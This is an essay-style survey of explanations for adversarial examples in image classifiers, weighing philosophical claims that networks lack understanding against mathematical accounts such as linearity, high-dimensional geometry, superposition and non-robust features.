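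Coelho Mollo and Millière think Harnad's proposal fails for a different reason. Connecting the word "panda" to a sensory representation only connects one representation to another, and does not explain how the sensory representation comes to be about pandas. They argue that the important kind of grounding is referential grounding, meaning whatever connects a representation to things in the world, and that a link to the senses does not provide it. They also distinguish grounding from understanding, since a system's states could be about the world even if the system understood nothing. Harnad later made a similar distinction, writing in a passage Bishop quotes that without feeling we would be grounded robots that merely acted as if they knew things.

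*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) considers Søgaard's suggestion that words in language models might have meaning because the pattern of distances between them matches the way people represent the world. If something similar applied to a classifier, its internal map might correctly place pandas near bears and far from buses. An attack would then misplace one picture on an otherwise good map, and the error would be weak evidence that the label "panda" meant nothing.

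### Adversarial examples as evidence

Some critics treat adversarial examples as evidence that networks don't understand. The most widely read statement of this view is probably Mitchell (2019), *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, an essay first published in the New York Times in November 2018. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota had wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever crash "the barrier of meaning", and Mitchell argued that it still had not. As evidence, she cited errors by several programs. Her phone had transcribed "the bareheaded man" as "the bear headed man", and Google Translate had translated a pig's "pen" as a writing pen. Vision programs had mislabelled other objects in a living room after researchers inserted a small elephant into the picture. She presented adversarial examples as a more worrying sign of the same problem, and wrote that a lack of humanlike understanding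 makes programs susceptible to such attacks.

These errors may have different causes, because different things would have prevented them. A translation program could use the fact that pigs don't fit inside writing pens to work out that "pen" means a sty, and such programs have since become much better at sentences of this kind. It is harder to name a fact about pandas that would have helped GoogLeNet. Knowing that pandas have black eye patches helps only a system that can find the patches in the pixels, and the attack interferes with that step. Missing common sense therefore explains the translation error much better than it explains GoogLeNet's error.

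Mitchell (2020) is more tentative in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, writing that a lack of understanding "may underlie" the unreliability of AI systems. The article reports on an October 2018 workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, attended by thirty researchers from AI, psychology, philosophy and other fields. The organisers had first asked them whether a lack of understanding makes deep networks susceptible to adversarial examples, and whether anyone could defend against the attacks without giving networks humanlike understanding. The participants shared the intuition that there is a barrier of meaning but considered "understanding" too ill-defined to settle such questions. They instead listed things that go along with understanding in people and animals, including basic knowledge of how objects behave, forming abstractions, actively seeking information, and knowing when one needs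 more of it.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *Making AI Meaningful Again*, are much more definite. They write that attackers can perturb networks easily "precisely because they do not learn what the images are about". Their example is a picture of a flagpole that a network labelled correctly until a slight perturbation changed its answer to "labrador". In their account, networks learn superficial regularities, such as green grass around cows and grey asphalt around cars. That would explain why a network might mislabel a cow on a road. But the perturbed flagpole still had the same background, so the network must have relied on something less obvious than grass or asphalt.

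Landgrebe and Smith use "meaning" for the relevance of things to human thought and action, which they connect with survival. This is close to the idea of significance, but they propose giving machines knowledge rather than needs. They want to combine networks with logical descriptions of the kinds of things in the world and how these relate to each other.

Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, would not count that as understanding, because they see logical labels as just more signs for a machine to process. Understanding in their strong sense requires a subject with an inner world, who is aware of a meaning instead of merely following rules. They link this to qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and say their conclusion coincides with Searle's. They also cite the panda attack as empirical evidence, arguing that the model failed because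 it had learned spurious correlations and did not understand what it is to be a panda.

They then accept that training can make models increasingly resistant to attacks, but say that a resistant model would still lack understanding because it would have no qualia. This weakens their evidence, because if resisting an attack wouldn't be a sign of understanding, it is hard to see why being fooled should be a sign that understanding is missing. Their main argument, which doesn't depend on the panda example, is that mechanical processing is enough to explain what current machines do, so there is no reason to suppose that the machines also understand.

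Garrido-Merchán and Blanco expect critics to object that their standard for understanding is too high for any machine ever to meet. They reply that they based it on observing how people, and probably some animals, understand things. They also allow that a future machine could have a subjective point of view.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl thinks that deep learning makes mistakes because it only fits curves to data, and that machines need to reason about causes. Bishop replies that causal reasoning would not be enough, because computation cannot produce understanding of anything. One of his examples is a toy turtle that Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed in 2018, which a network labelled "rifle" from every viewpoint they tested. Bishop says people still see a turtle because they understand what turtles are and so can ignore incidental details.

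That last claim describes how understanding could prevent errors, as an explanation of adversarial examples should. But Bishop bases his general conclusion, that no computer could understand, on arguments such as the Chinese room, which would apply equally to a program that labelled every turtle correctly. The misclassified turtle therefore doesn't support that conclusion.

### A refused loan and an altered photograph

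Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, start with counterfactual explanations, a method for explaining automated decisions that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2018. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. In their example, a bank refuses someone a loan because she earns £30,000, and tells her that it would have offered the loan if she had earned £45,000.

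To find such an explanation, a computer looks for the input *x'* closest to the actual input *x* that gets a different answer:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \ne y$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *y* is its original answer, *y'* is the desired answer, and *d* measures distance. Szegedy and colleagues used the same search in 2013 to find adversarial examples, with straight-line distance as *d*. The search therefore produces both helpful explanations and baffling errors, depending on the field.

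Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by taking their income in thousands of pounds, subtracting 5 for each missed payment, and then subtracting another 35. It grants the loan if the score is at least zero. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and two missed payments scores 30 − 10 − 35 = −15, so the bank refuses. She would score zero and get the loan if her income were £45,000, or if it were £35,000 and she had no missed payments.

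Which of these is closer depends on *d*. If £1,000 and one missed payment each count as one unit, the first change is 15 units and the second is 5 + 2 = 7, so the second is closer. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by how much that quantity typically varies. If incomes typically vary by £15,000 and missed payments by 0.5, the first change is 1 unit and the second is about 4.3, so the computer would report the change in income alone.

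The table sets the loan beside a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, with made-up pixel values.

| | Loan application | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | Income of £30,000, two missed payments | 196,608 colour values |
| Original answer | Refuse | "Panda" |
| Nearby input | Income of £45,000, two missed payments | The same values, with tiny changes to most of them |
| New answer | Grant | "Gibbon" |
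| Explanation in words | With an income of £45,000, you would have got the loan | If the first value had been 0.503 instead of 0.500, the second 0.211 instead of 0.214, and so on, the label would have been "gibbon" |

Wachter and colleagues knew about the connection and gave two reasons why adversarial examples are not good explanations. The first is that researchers who study attacks mostly use distance measures that favour small changes to many values. The second is that the resulting pictures do not come from the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. They point out that Su and colleagues fooled networks by changing a single pixel, a simple and visible change that explains nothing. They add that altered pictures can exist in the real world, since people have printed them and photographed the prints.

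Browne and Swift conclude that the difference lies in what the numbers stand for. People know what an income is and can judge whether it should affect a loan. Even a counterfactual that revealed racial discrimination would be informative, because it would give the applicant grounds to challenge the decision. The redness of one pixel has no such connection to anything people care about in the picture. A useful explanation of an image label would have to refer to parts of the network that correspond to human concepts. One example would be that a picture would have been labeled "car" instead of "building" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active.

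In 2020 such units seemed to be rare. Browne and Swift mention one that Olah and colleagues found, which responded to many kinds of sports balls, but they also mention one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Many others had no meaning that anyone could identify. Browne and Swift wrote that either researchers lacked the tools to find the meanings in hidden layers, or the layers had none.

Their argument explains well why adversarial examples are so unhelpful as explanations, but it doesn't show that a lack of understanding makes networks easy to fool. The bank's scoring rule is a simple formula with no understanding of money, yet its counterfactuals are clear because its designers chose income and missed payments as the inputs. So people can understand an explanation even when the system doesn't understand its input.

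Finding meaningful units inside a network would also leave part of the error unexplained. Suppose GoogLeNet had a unit that responded to black eye patches, and the attack made it stop responding. That would explain the change to "gibbon" much better than a list of pixel values would. But the patches are still in the picture, so we would then have to explain why the unit no longer responds to them.

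### From strange errors to no understanding

Critics who argue that a network understands nothing because it makes errors no person would make are assuming that anything that understood what a panda is would not be fooled by the altered picture. People with face blindness give a reason to doubt this. Some of them can't recognise their own sister in a photograph, but they still know what a sister is and who theirs is, and can show it in other ways, such as recognising her voice or describing her childhood. A classifier can only assign labels, so it has no other way to show what it understands. Its mistakes are therefore stronger evidence of missing understanding than theirs are, but partly because we have so little evidence of any kind about the classifier.

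Someone who had never seen or heard of a panda would still say that the original and altered photographs showed the same animal. So Bishop cannot be quite right that people see past the changes because they understand the particular thing in the picture.

The critic's best response is that a human viewer understands something more general, namely that the world contains solid objects with surfaces and that specks of colour don't turn one animal into another. Landgrebe and Smith cite studies suggesting that infants keep track of solid, bounded objects long before they learn grammar, and basic knowledge of objects was also on the Santa Fe list. This makes the view more plausible, because the missing understanding would affect every picture and could explain why networks fail on pandas, flagpoles and turtles alike. However, the viewer may ignore the changes only because she can't see them, which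 requires no knowledge of objects.

Even if the critic is right about objects, "understands nothing" is a much stronger conclusion than "lacks something important". One of the Santa Fe participants suggested a test for whether a machine understands a word such as "jump". The machine should be able to jump when asked, point out someone else who is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, avoid hitting the ceiling, and jump gently near people. A machine could pass only some parts of this test. A classifier that reliably picks out jumping people in ordinary photographs would pass at most the second part, and a successful attack would show that it passes even that part only under certain conditions. This seems to be a limited and fragile understanding of "jump", if it is understanding at all.

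This may be too low a standard for understanding, because if every partial success counts, a thermostat understands a little about warmth. Mitchell asks what distinguishes representing something, as a thermostat represents temperature, from really understanding it. Another participant thought that anyone who believes understanding is a single process should have to show that this is true in people. If understanding is instead a collection of separate abilities, the question "does the network understand pandas?" may have no yes-or-no answer, and adversarial examples would be evidence about only one or two of those abilities.

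Mitchell also asks whether machines could understand differently from people, and her earlier essay denied only that they understand "in any humanlike way". Perhaps a network has its own category that matches our word "panda" on ordinary photographs but differs from it on altered ones. This would explain how such an accurate network can make such strange errors. But if the altered picture falls outside the network's category, then the network applied that category correctly, and its answer is wrong only by the standard of our word. Anyone who defends this kind of understanding therefore has to say which category the output is about, because that determines whether the network made a mistake.

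## The view that the mathematics of classifiers is explanation enough

Many machine learning researchers think they can explain why GoogLeNet classified the altered panda image as a gibbon without deciding what, if anything, the label "gibbon" means to the network. Their starting point is that a classifier adds up thousands of small contributions, so nudging them all in the same direction can change the total. Researchers have since proposed several other mathematical explanations, which differ over whether the main cause is the shape of the network's responses, the shape of the data, the amount of training data, or the way a network stores what it has learned.

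### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the simplest kind of classifier, which has no hidden layers. Its score is a single weighted sum of the *n* numbers in a picture, written *w·x*. Suppose a high score favours "gibbon" over "panda", and an attacker may change each number by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative:

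$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(w), \qquad w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

If the weights have an average size of *m*, the score rises by ε*mn*. This increase grows with *n*, the number of values in the picture, even though no single value changes by more than ε.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.007, as it was for the panda, each change raises the score by only 0.00007, but together the changes raise it by about 10.5. An original score of −5 would rise to about 5.5, and the probability that the two-class version of softmax gives "gibbon" would rise from 0.7% to 99.6%.

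Suppose someone flips a coin for each number to decide whether to raise or lower it by 0.007. Most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.00007 times the square root of 150,528, which is about 0.03. The probability stays at about 0.7%. This is why random noise had little effect on the classification of digits in the 2013 experiments, even though changes of the same size in a chosen direction had a large effect.

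The original score was also the result of positive and negative contributions nearly cancelling out. If the numbers in the photograph average 0.5, the absolute values of the contributions total about 750, but the contributions themselves add up to about −5, so the attacker only has to upset the balance slightly.

Over a small enough range of inputs, a deep network behaves much like a single weighted sum, with the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels in place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to design the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack they used on the panda. It moves every pixel value by ε according to the sign of its gradient. For a two-label classifier with no hidden layers, this gives exactly the most damaging perturbation under an L∞ limit. One such classifier confused handwritten 3s and 7s 1.6% of the time, and the attack with ε = 0.25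 raised its error rate to 99%.

For a deep network the method is only an approximation, so its success is evidence that the network is close to linear. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, misclassified 87.15% of the pictures altered with ε = 0.1.

### Too linear, not too complicated

Earlier explanations blamed the opposite property, the ability of deep networks to represent very complicated functions. Researchers suspected that the boundaries between labels twisted in ways the training pictures did not constrain, perhaps because the networks had overfitted, or learned accidents of their training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) attributes to Szegedy and colleagues the related idea that adversarial examples lie in small, improbable pockets scattered densely among ordinary pictures. It contrasts this with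 Tanay and Griffin's proposal that the boundary is tilted.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are too linear, partly because engineers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. They took a picture of a handwritten 4 and moved it steadily along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method. The logits changed in nearly straight lines, and the network kept giving wrong answers over a wide range of ε, the size of the change. An attacker therefore only needs to move the image far enough in roughly the right direction, rather than find a small pocket of inputs that fool the network.

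Broad regions of error also help to explain transfer, since two networks are more likely to share a broad region than a tiny pocket. But networks often give the same wrong label too, and Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this is because they all resemble the same linear classifier. They made adversarial digits for a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier with no hidden layers and on a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near stored points. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

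The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Averaging the answers of twelve ordinary networks should have removed the quirks of any one of them, but the error rate was still 91.1%.

This is good evidence that linearity contributes to the errors, but the number of inputs can't fully explain them. Suppose we enlarge a picture by copying each pixel into a block of four, and copy the weights to match. The attacker can now shift the score four times as far, but the ordinary score is also four times as large, so the attack is no more effective than before. Having more inputs makes a classifier easier to fool when its weights are spread over many patterns that contribute little to its ordinary score. The linear argument does not explain why training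 produces such weights. One answer, discussed in the next section, is that these patterns help predict the labels.

Linearity also doesn't make vulnerability unavoidable. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with a hidden layer can, in principle, represent a function that resists small perturbations. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for this resistance.

### Training against the worst case

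Adversarial training teaches a network to classify altered pictures correctly as well as ordinary ones. Goodfellow and colleagues based half of the loss on ordinary pictures and half on pictures altered by the fast gradient sign method, and they recomputed the altered pictures as the network changed. This reduced a network's error rate on altered MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the altered digits it misclassified.

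The improvement was smaller than it seemed. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) recount in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that attacks that took several steps soon got past networks trained against a single step. Wiyatno and colleagues attribute the apparent protection to gradient masking, in which the network's gradient is no longer useful to the attacker. The damaging perturbations still exist, but the attacker has to find them in another way.

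Madry and colleagues developed a stronger version in 2017. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, write the problem it tries to solve as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x')\right]$$

The inner part is a search for the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average of those worst losses. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent. They take a small step in the direction that raises the loss, move any number that is now more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and repeat.

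For the linear classifier, the inner part can be solved exactly. The worst perturbation moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which was 10.5 in the worked example. To do well, the classifier must either learn scores that are on the correct side of zero by more than 10.5 or cut the weights that add little to its ordinary accuracy.

Schmidt and colleagues found that this method gave about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures a network still labels correctly under the strongest attack the testers can find within ε. On CIFAR-10 the method gave 47%, although the same network labelled about 87% of unaltered test pictures correctly. The network resisted attacks on almost all of its training pictures but often failed to do so on new ones. A later section covers more recent scores.

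### Resisting attacks takes more data

That gap suggested that the training set might be too small. To test whether resisting attacks inherently takes more data, Schmidt and colleagues studied an artificial problem with two classes. Each class is a cloud of points around its own centre, and one centre is the negative of the other.

In a small made-up case, each example is a list of 10,000 numbers. In the first class, each number is a hidden value of 1 or −1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. In the second class, the hidden values have the opposite signs. A learner uses a single example of the first class as its weights. For a new example of that class, the hidden values match those in the weights and add about 10,000 to the score. The noise typically changes the score by about 2,600, so the learner is almost always right.

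But the weights are mostly noise, and their average size is about 4. By the linear formula, an attacker with ε = 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 × 10,000 × 4, or about 10,000, which is enough to make about half of the answers wrong. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks tenfold, their average size falls to about 1, and the attacker can lower the score by only about 2,500.

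In the general result, the list has length *d*, and the noise is about as large as it can be while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The number of examples needed to resist attacks then grows in proportion to ε²√*d*. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method could do much better. Their proof needs only one perturbation per class, so the same changes would fool different classifiers, which also explains transfer in this artificial problem.

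In another artificial problem, every number in an input is 1 or −1, and some are flipped at random. A classifier that uses a weighted sum still needs many more examples to resist attacks than to label ordinary inputs. A classifier that first rounds each number to 1 or −1 needs no extra examples, because rounding removes any small change. MNIST digits are mostly pure black or white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network gave nearly the best resistance then known at ε = 0.1. Success on MNIST is therefore a poor guide to what will work on photographs.

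I find this the most illuminating of the mathematical results because it explains how a learner can be very accurate and still easy to fool without any defect in its design. It is less useful for predicting what will happen with real photographs, which aren't clouds of random noise around two opposite centres. The proofs also leave some constants unspecified, so an engineer can't use them to calculate how many training images would be enough.

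### Errors nearby in high dimensions

Another line of work considers the space in which the pictures lie. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a dataset of points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points to classify which sphere each point was on, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

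They then slid points along the surface of the inner sphere, looking for mistakes. They found mistakes at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

The explanation uses a fact about spheres. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps those errors as far as possible from everything else is a single cap around one pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches down to a latitude of about 79 degrees, so a random point is on average about 79 degrees away from it. But on a sphere with 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap with the same share of it has to reach down to about 6 degrees. For a share of errors μ and a sphere in *n* dimensions, the greatest possible average distance to the nearest error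 is roughly

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the top share μ of a bell curve. The table gives the distance as an angle.

| Share of the sphere the classifier gets wrong | Average distance to an error, ordinary globe | Average distance to an error, 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79° | 6° |
| 0.1% | 86° | 8° |
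| One in a million | 90° | 12° |

In 500 dimensions, cutting a classifier's error rate by a factor of ten thousand only doubles the distance to the nearest error. This holds for any model, and the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to the greatest distance possible for their error rates. If photographs were like this, explaining why networks are easy to fool would only require explaining why they make any errors at all.

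Photographs and handwritten digits don't seem to be like this. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on MNIST that got 0.7% of the digits wrong, and the average L2 distance to the nearest error was 1.3. They then constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of the digits, and the average distance to it was 6.59. So the geometry of MNIST would allow a network with about as many errors to be roughly five times harder to fool, and something else must explain why the actual network wasn't.

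*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that, after training on a modest amount of data, makes almost no errors even on the spheres, with or without an attack. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius *r* are almost always about 1.41*r* apart. Points on the inner sphere are therefore closer to each other than to anything on the outer one, so a program that links all pairs below a certain distance puts them in one group. This result is consistent with the table, because the distance limit applies only to classifiers that make errors.

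Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, propose a different geometric cause. They consider data that lie on a thin surface within the much larger space of possible inputs. Photographs may be like this, since most lists of pixel values look like static. A classifier can learn the right labels on the surface but still give wrong ones just off it, and a space with many dimensions has many directions that lead off the surface. This fits the panda, whose perturbation looked like static. But adversarial examples don't have to lie off the surface, because the points that fooled the sphere classifier were still on their sphere.

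Shafahi and colleagues tried to show that some problems make adversarial examples inescapable for every classifier. They treat a picture as a point in a cube with *n* dimensions, one for each number from 0 to 1. Take a class *c* to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let *U* be the highest density the class reaches anywhere, where 1 would mean that it is spread evenly over the whole cube. For a random member of the class, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong already or can be made to do so by a change of L2 size ε is at least

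$$1 - U \, \frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

With *U* = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. A change of that size is as large as turning one greyscale pixel from black to white. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises related results by Fawzi, Mahloujifar and their colleagues, in which a sphere, ball or cube is divided into a few sizeable regions and most points are close to a region other than their own.

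The formula depends heavily on *U*. Suppose the members of a class are spread evenly over only half of the range of each number. *U* is then 2 to the power 150,528 for a photograph with 150,528 numbers, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129. A change of that size would mean changing every number by a third of its range, which anyone would notice. By comparison, a change of 0.007 to every number has an L2 size of only 2.7.

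Another, more general reason to doubt that this theorem explains the panda is that it covers any way of dividing pictures into classes, including the way people do it. If panda photographs met its conditions for a tiny ε, almost every one would be within ε of a picture that people would not call a panda. But researchers choose ε so that people don't change their answer, so panda photographs must be too concentrated for the theorem to apply at that scale. Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data, not the number of dimensions.

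The theorem and the sphere result leave open whether real classes lie so close together that no classifier could separate them safely. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends earlier work by Bhagoji and colleagues on that possibility. Its limits on robustness apply even to a classifier that makes no errors on ordinary inputs. But people still recognize a panda after invisible changes to the image, which suggests that the classes are far enough apart in that case.

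### Features that share neurons

The most recent explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. Researchers who study networks' internals often describe a layer's activity as a sum of features, each a direction in the space of the neurons' activities. A layer of 500 neurons can have only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold many more features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlaps usually cause little trouble because most features are absent from any one picture.

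In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested that an attacker could exploit the overlaps. Suppose one feature responds to black eye patches and has an overlap of −0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. An attacker who raises each of those features by 0.1 lowers the reading for eye patches by only 0.01 per feature, but by 0.5 in total. This would explain how a network could stop detecting patches that are still plainly visible. The linear argument then applies inside the network, where the troublesome weights arise because the network had more features to store than neurons to store them in.

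Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more of them and generally made the networks easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training led the networks to store fewer features per neuron. So in these small models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other.

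Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their artificial task has a correct answer for every possible input, so they could check whether an attack had fooled the network or had really changed the class. When the network had as many neurons as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer neurons than classes, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones.

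They also changed how often attacks transferred between separately trained networks by changing the data. When the inputs for different classes were unrelated, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 98% when the inputs for neighbouring classes tended to occur together in a fixed cycle, and the networks all arrived at nearly the same arrangement. The earlier puzzle was why networks with different training histories share their mistakes. In this case, they did so because a pattern in the data forced them to store the classes in the same way.

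The results for image classifiers are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the labels. An attack that changes a network's answer from truck to car also changes the logits for horses and ships, and the team measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted these side effects. With two neurons for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89. With ten neurons, it was 0.16, though attacks still succeeded. The team concluded that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. Superposition can also arise without a deliberately narrow layer. A strong penalty on large weights led a wider network to use only a few dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

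Nobody can yet directly control superposition in a large network or count the network's features. Gorton and Lewis therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. It rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively holds. They found that adversarial training raised the number to as much as double on simple two-class tasks but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Networks with more neurons were more likely to show an increase.

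The two findings may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis studied networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to reduce superposition on a task that hard. But if networks can become harder to fool while their superposition increases, reducing superposition can't be the only way adversarial training works. Both teams also used a measuring tool whose results vary with its settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using their numbers only for comparisons.

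### Whether meaning has anything left to explain

Researchers who favour these explanations can argue that none of them depends on meaning. Their argument is strongest for the artificial problems. A random point on a 500-dimensional sphere doesn't represent anything, so a classifier has no meaning to miss. Yet classifiers trained on such points are easy to fool, for reasons that mathematicians can write down. It therefore seems unnecessary to use missing meaning to explain why classifiers of photographs are fooled too.

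A critic of AI can reply that describing the mechanism doesn't rule out a lack of meaning as the explanation. A student who has memorised the answers to last year's physics exam may fail when the teacher changes the numbers. A neuroscientist might one day trace that failure from cell to cell without using the word "understanding", but the student would still have failed because he didn't understand the physics. In the same way, the weighted sum could be what a lack of understanding consists of in a classifier.

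Some remarks by researchers who explain adversarial examples mathematically also support the view that classifiers lack understanding. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it, and wrote that they are "not learning the true underlying concepts". Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, using a boundary that depended on 500 numbers. Most of these numbers were wrong, but the errors cancelled so well that the network almost never mislabelled a random point. They described such a model as "misunderstanding" the task.

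The reply shows that the two kinds of explanation are compatible, but it doesn't show that the lack of meaning explains anything. We can say that the student failed because he didn't understand, since we know that students who do understand can cope with new numbers. The critic similarly needs to show that understanding removes the weakness the mathematics describes.

The result about training data leaves the most room for missing meaning as an explanation. Schmidt and colleagues proved their limit for a learner that starts without knowing which differences separate the classes. A learner that already knew those differences would need no examples. People looking at a panda may be closer to that position, because they already know a great deal about solid objects and light. If understanding a picture consists of such knowledge, then the extra training data would substitute for understanding,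 and a lack of understanding would be a real cause of the errors.

A mathematician could accept all of this and call what people have "prior information". The rounding step for MNIST gave a network the prior information that slight changes in the darkness of the ink don't matter. This made the network much harder to fool, but it seems very unlikely to have given it any grasp of what a digit is. The critic can answer that the step worked because an engineer who understood digits chose it, and that it protects against only one kind of change. No such simple rule is known for photographs of pandas, where a faint difference in shade may be noise in one place and the edge of an ear in another.

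## The view that networks respond to real patterns that people cannot see

The linear argument does not explain why training gives any weight to so many faint patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that these patterns help predict the labels. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so it does not favour a panda's ears over an invisible pattern in the pixels that predicts the label equally well. On this view, GoogLeNet labelled the altered panda "gibbon" because the attack had added a pattern that also occurs in ordinary photographs of gibbons.

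### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They shift and scale each feature so that it averages 0 and has a variance of 1 over the dataset. Suppose there are only two classes, and let *y* be 1 for a panda and −1 for a gibbon. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

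$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst change that the attacker may make to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\eta\| \le \varepsilon} \; y \cdot f(x+\eta)\right] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can make the feature point to the wrong label.

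Suppose the same pattern of faint specks raises or lowers each of the 150,528 numbers in every panda photograph by 0.003, and every gibbon photograph contains the reverse pattern. Each number also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, so nobody could see the specks. But a classifier can add the numbers that the panda pattern raises and subtract those it lowers. The pattern then contributes about 452 to the total for a panda and −452 for a gibbon, while the random variation typically shifts the total by only 39, so the classifier would almost never be wrong.

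An attacker who may change each number by 0.007 can shift the total by 1,054, enough to take a panda's total from 452 to −602. The altered picture then has a stronger gibbon pattern than real gibbon photographs. Something like this might explain why GoogLeNet was more confident in "gibbon" than it had been in "panda". This example is simpler than real photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to vary together.

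The attack works because a change can be small by one measure and large by another. A change of 0.007 is tiny in pixel values, but it shifts the total by 27 standard deviations of its usual random variation. Ilyas and colleagues proved, for a classifier that separates two bell-shaped clouds of points, that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between these two measures. Adversarial training leads such a classifier to use a blend of them. They concluded that adversarial examples are a fundamentally human phenomenon, since people choose which changes count as small.

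### Training on filtered pictures

To test the idea on photographs, the team first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They started with an adversarially trained network, which they assumed relied on robust features. For each training picture, say of a dog, they recorded the network's activity in the last layer before the labels. They then took another training picture at random, perhaps of a ship, and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until it produced nearly the same activity. The adjusted picture went into a new training set with the label "dog". Because they had picked the ship at random, whatever remained of it could not help predict "dog".

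The team then trained a new network on these pictures without any attacks. As a control, they used the same method to build another set of pictures, starting from a network without adversarial training. The table shows how often each network labelled the original test pictures correctly, before and after attacks of two L2 sizes.

| How the network learned | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
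|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, filtered pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

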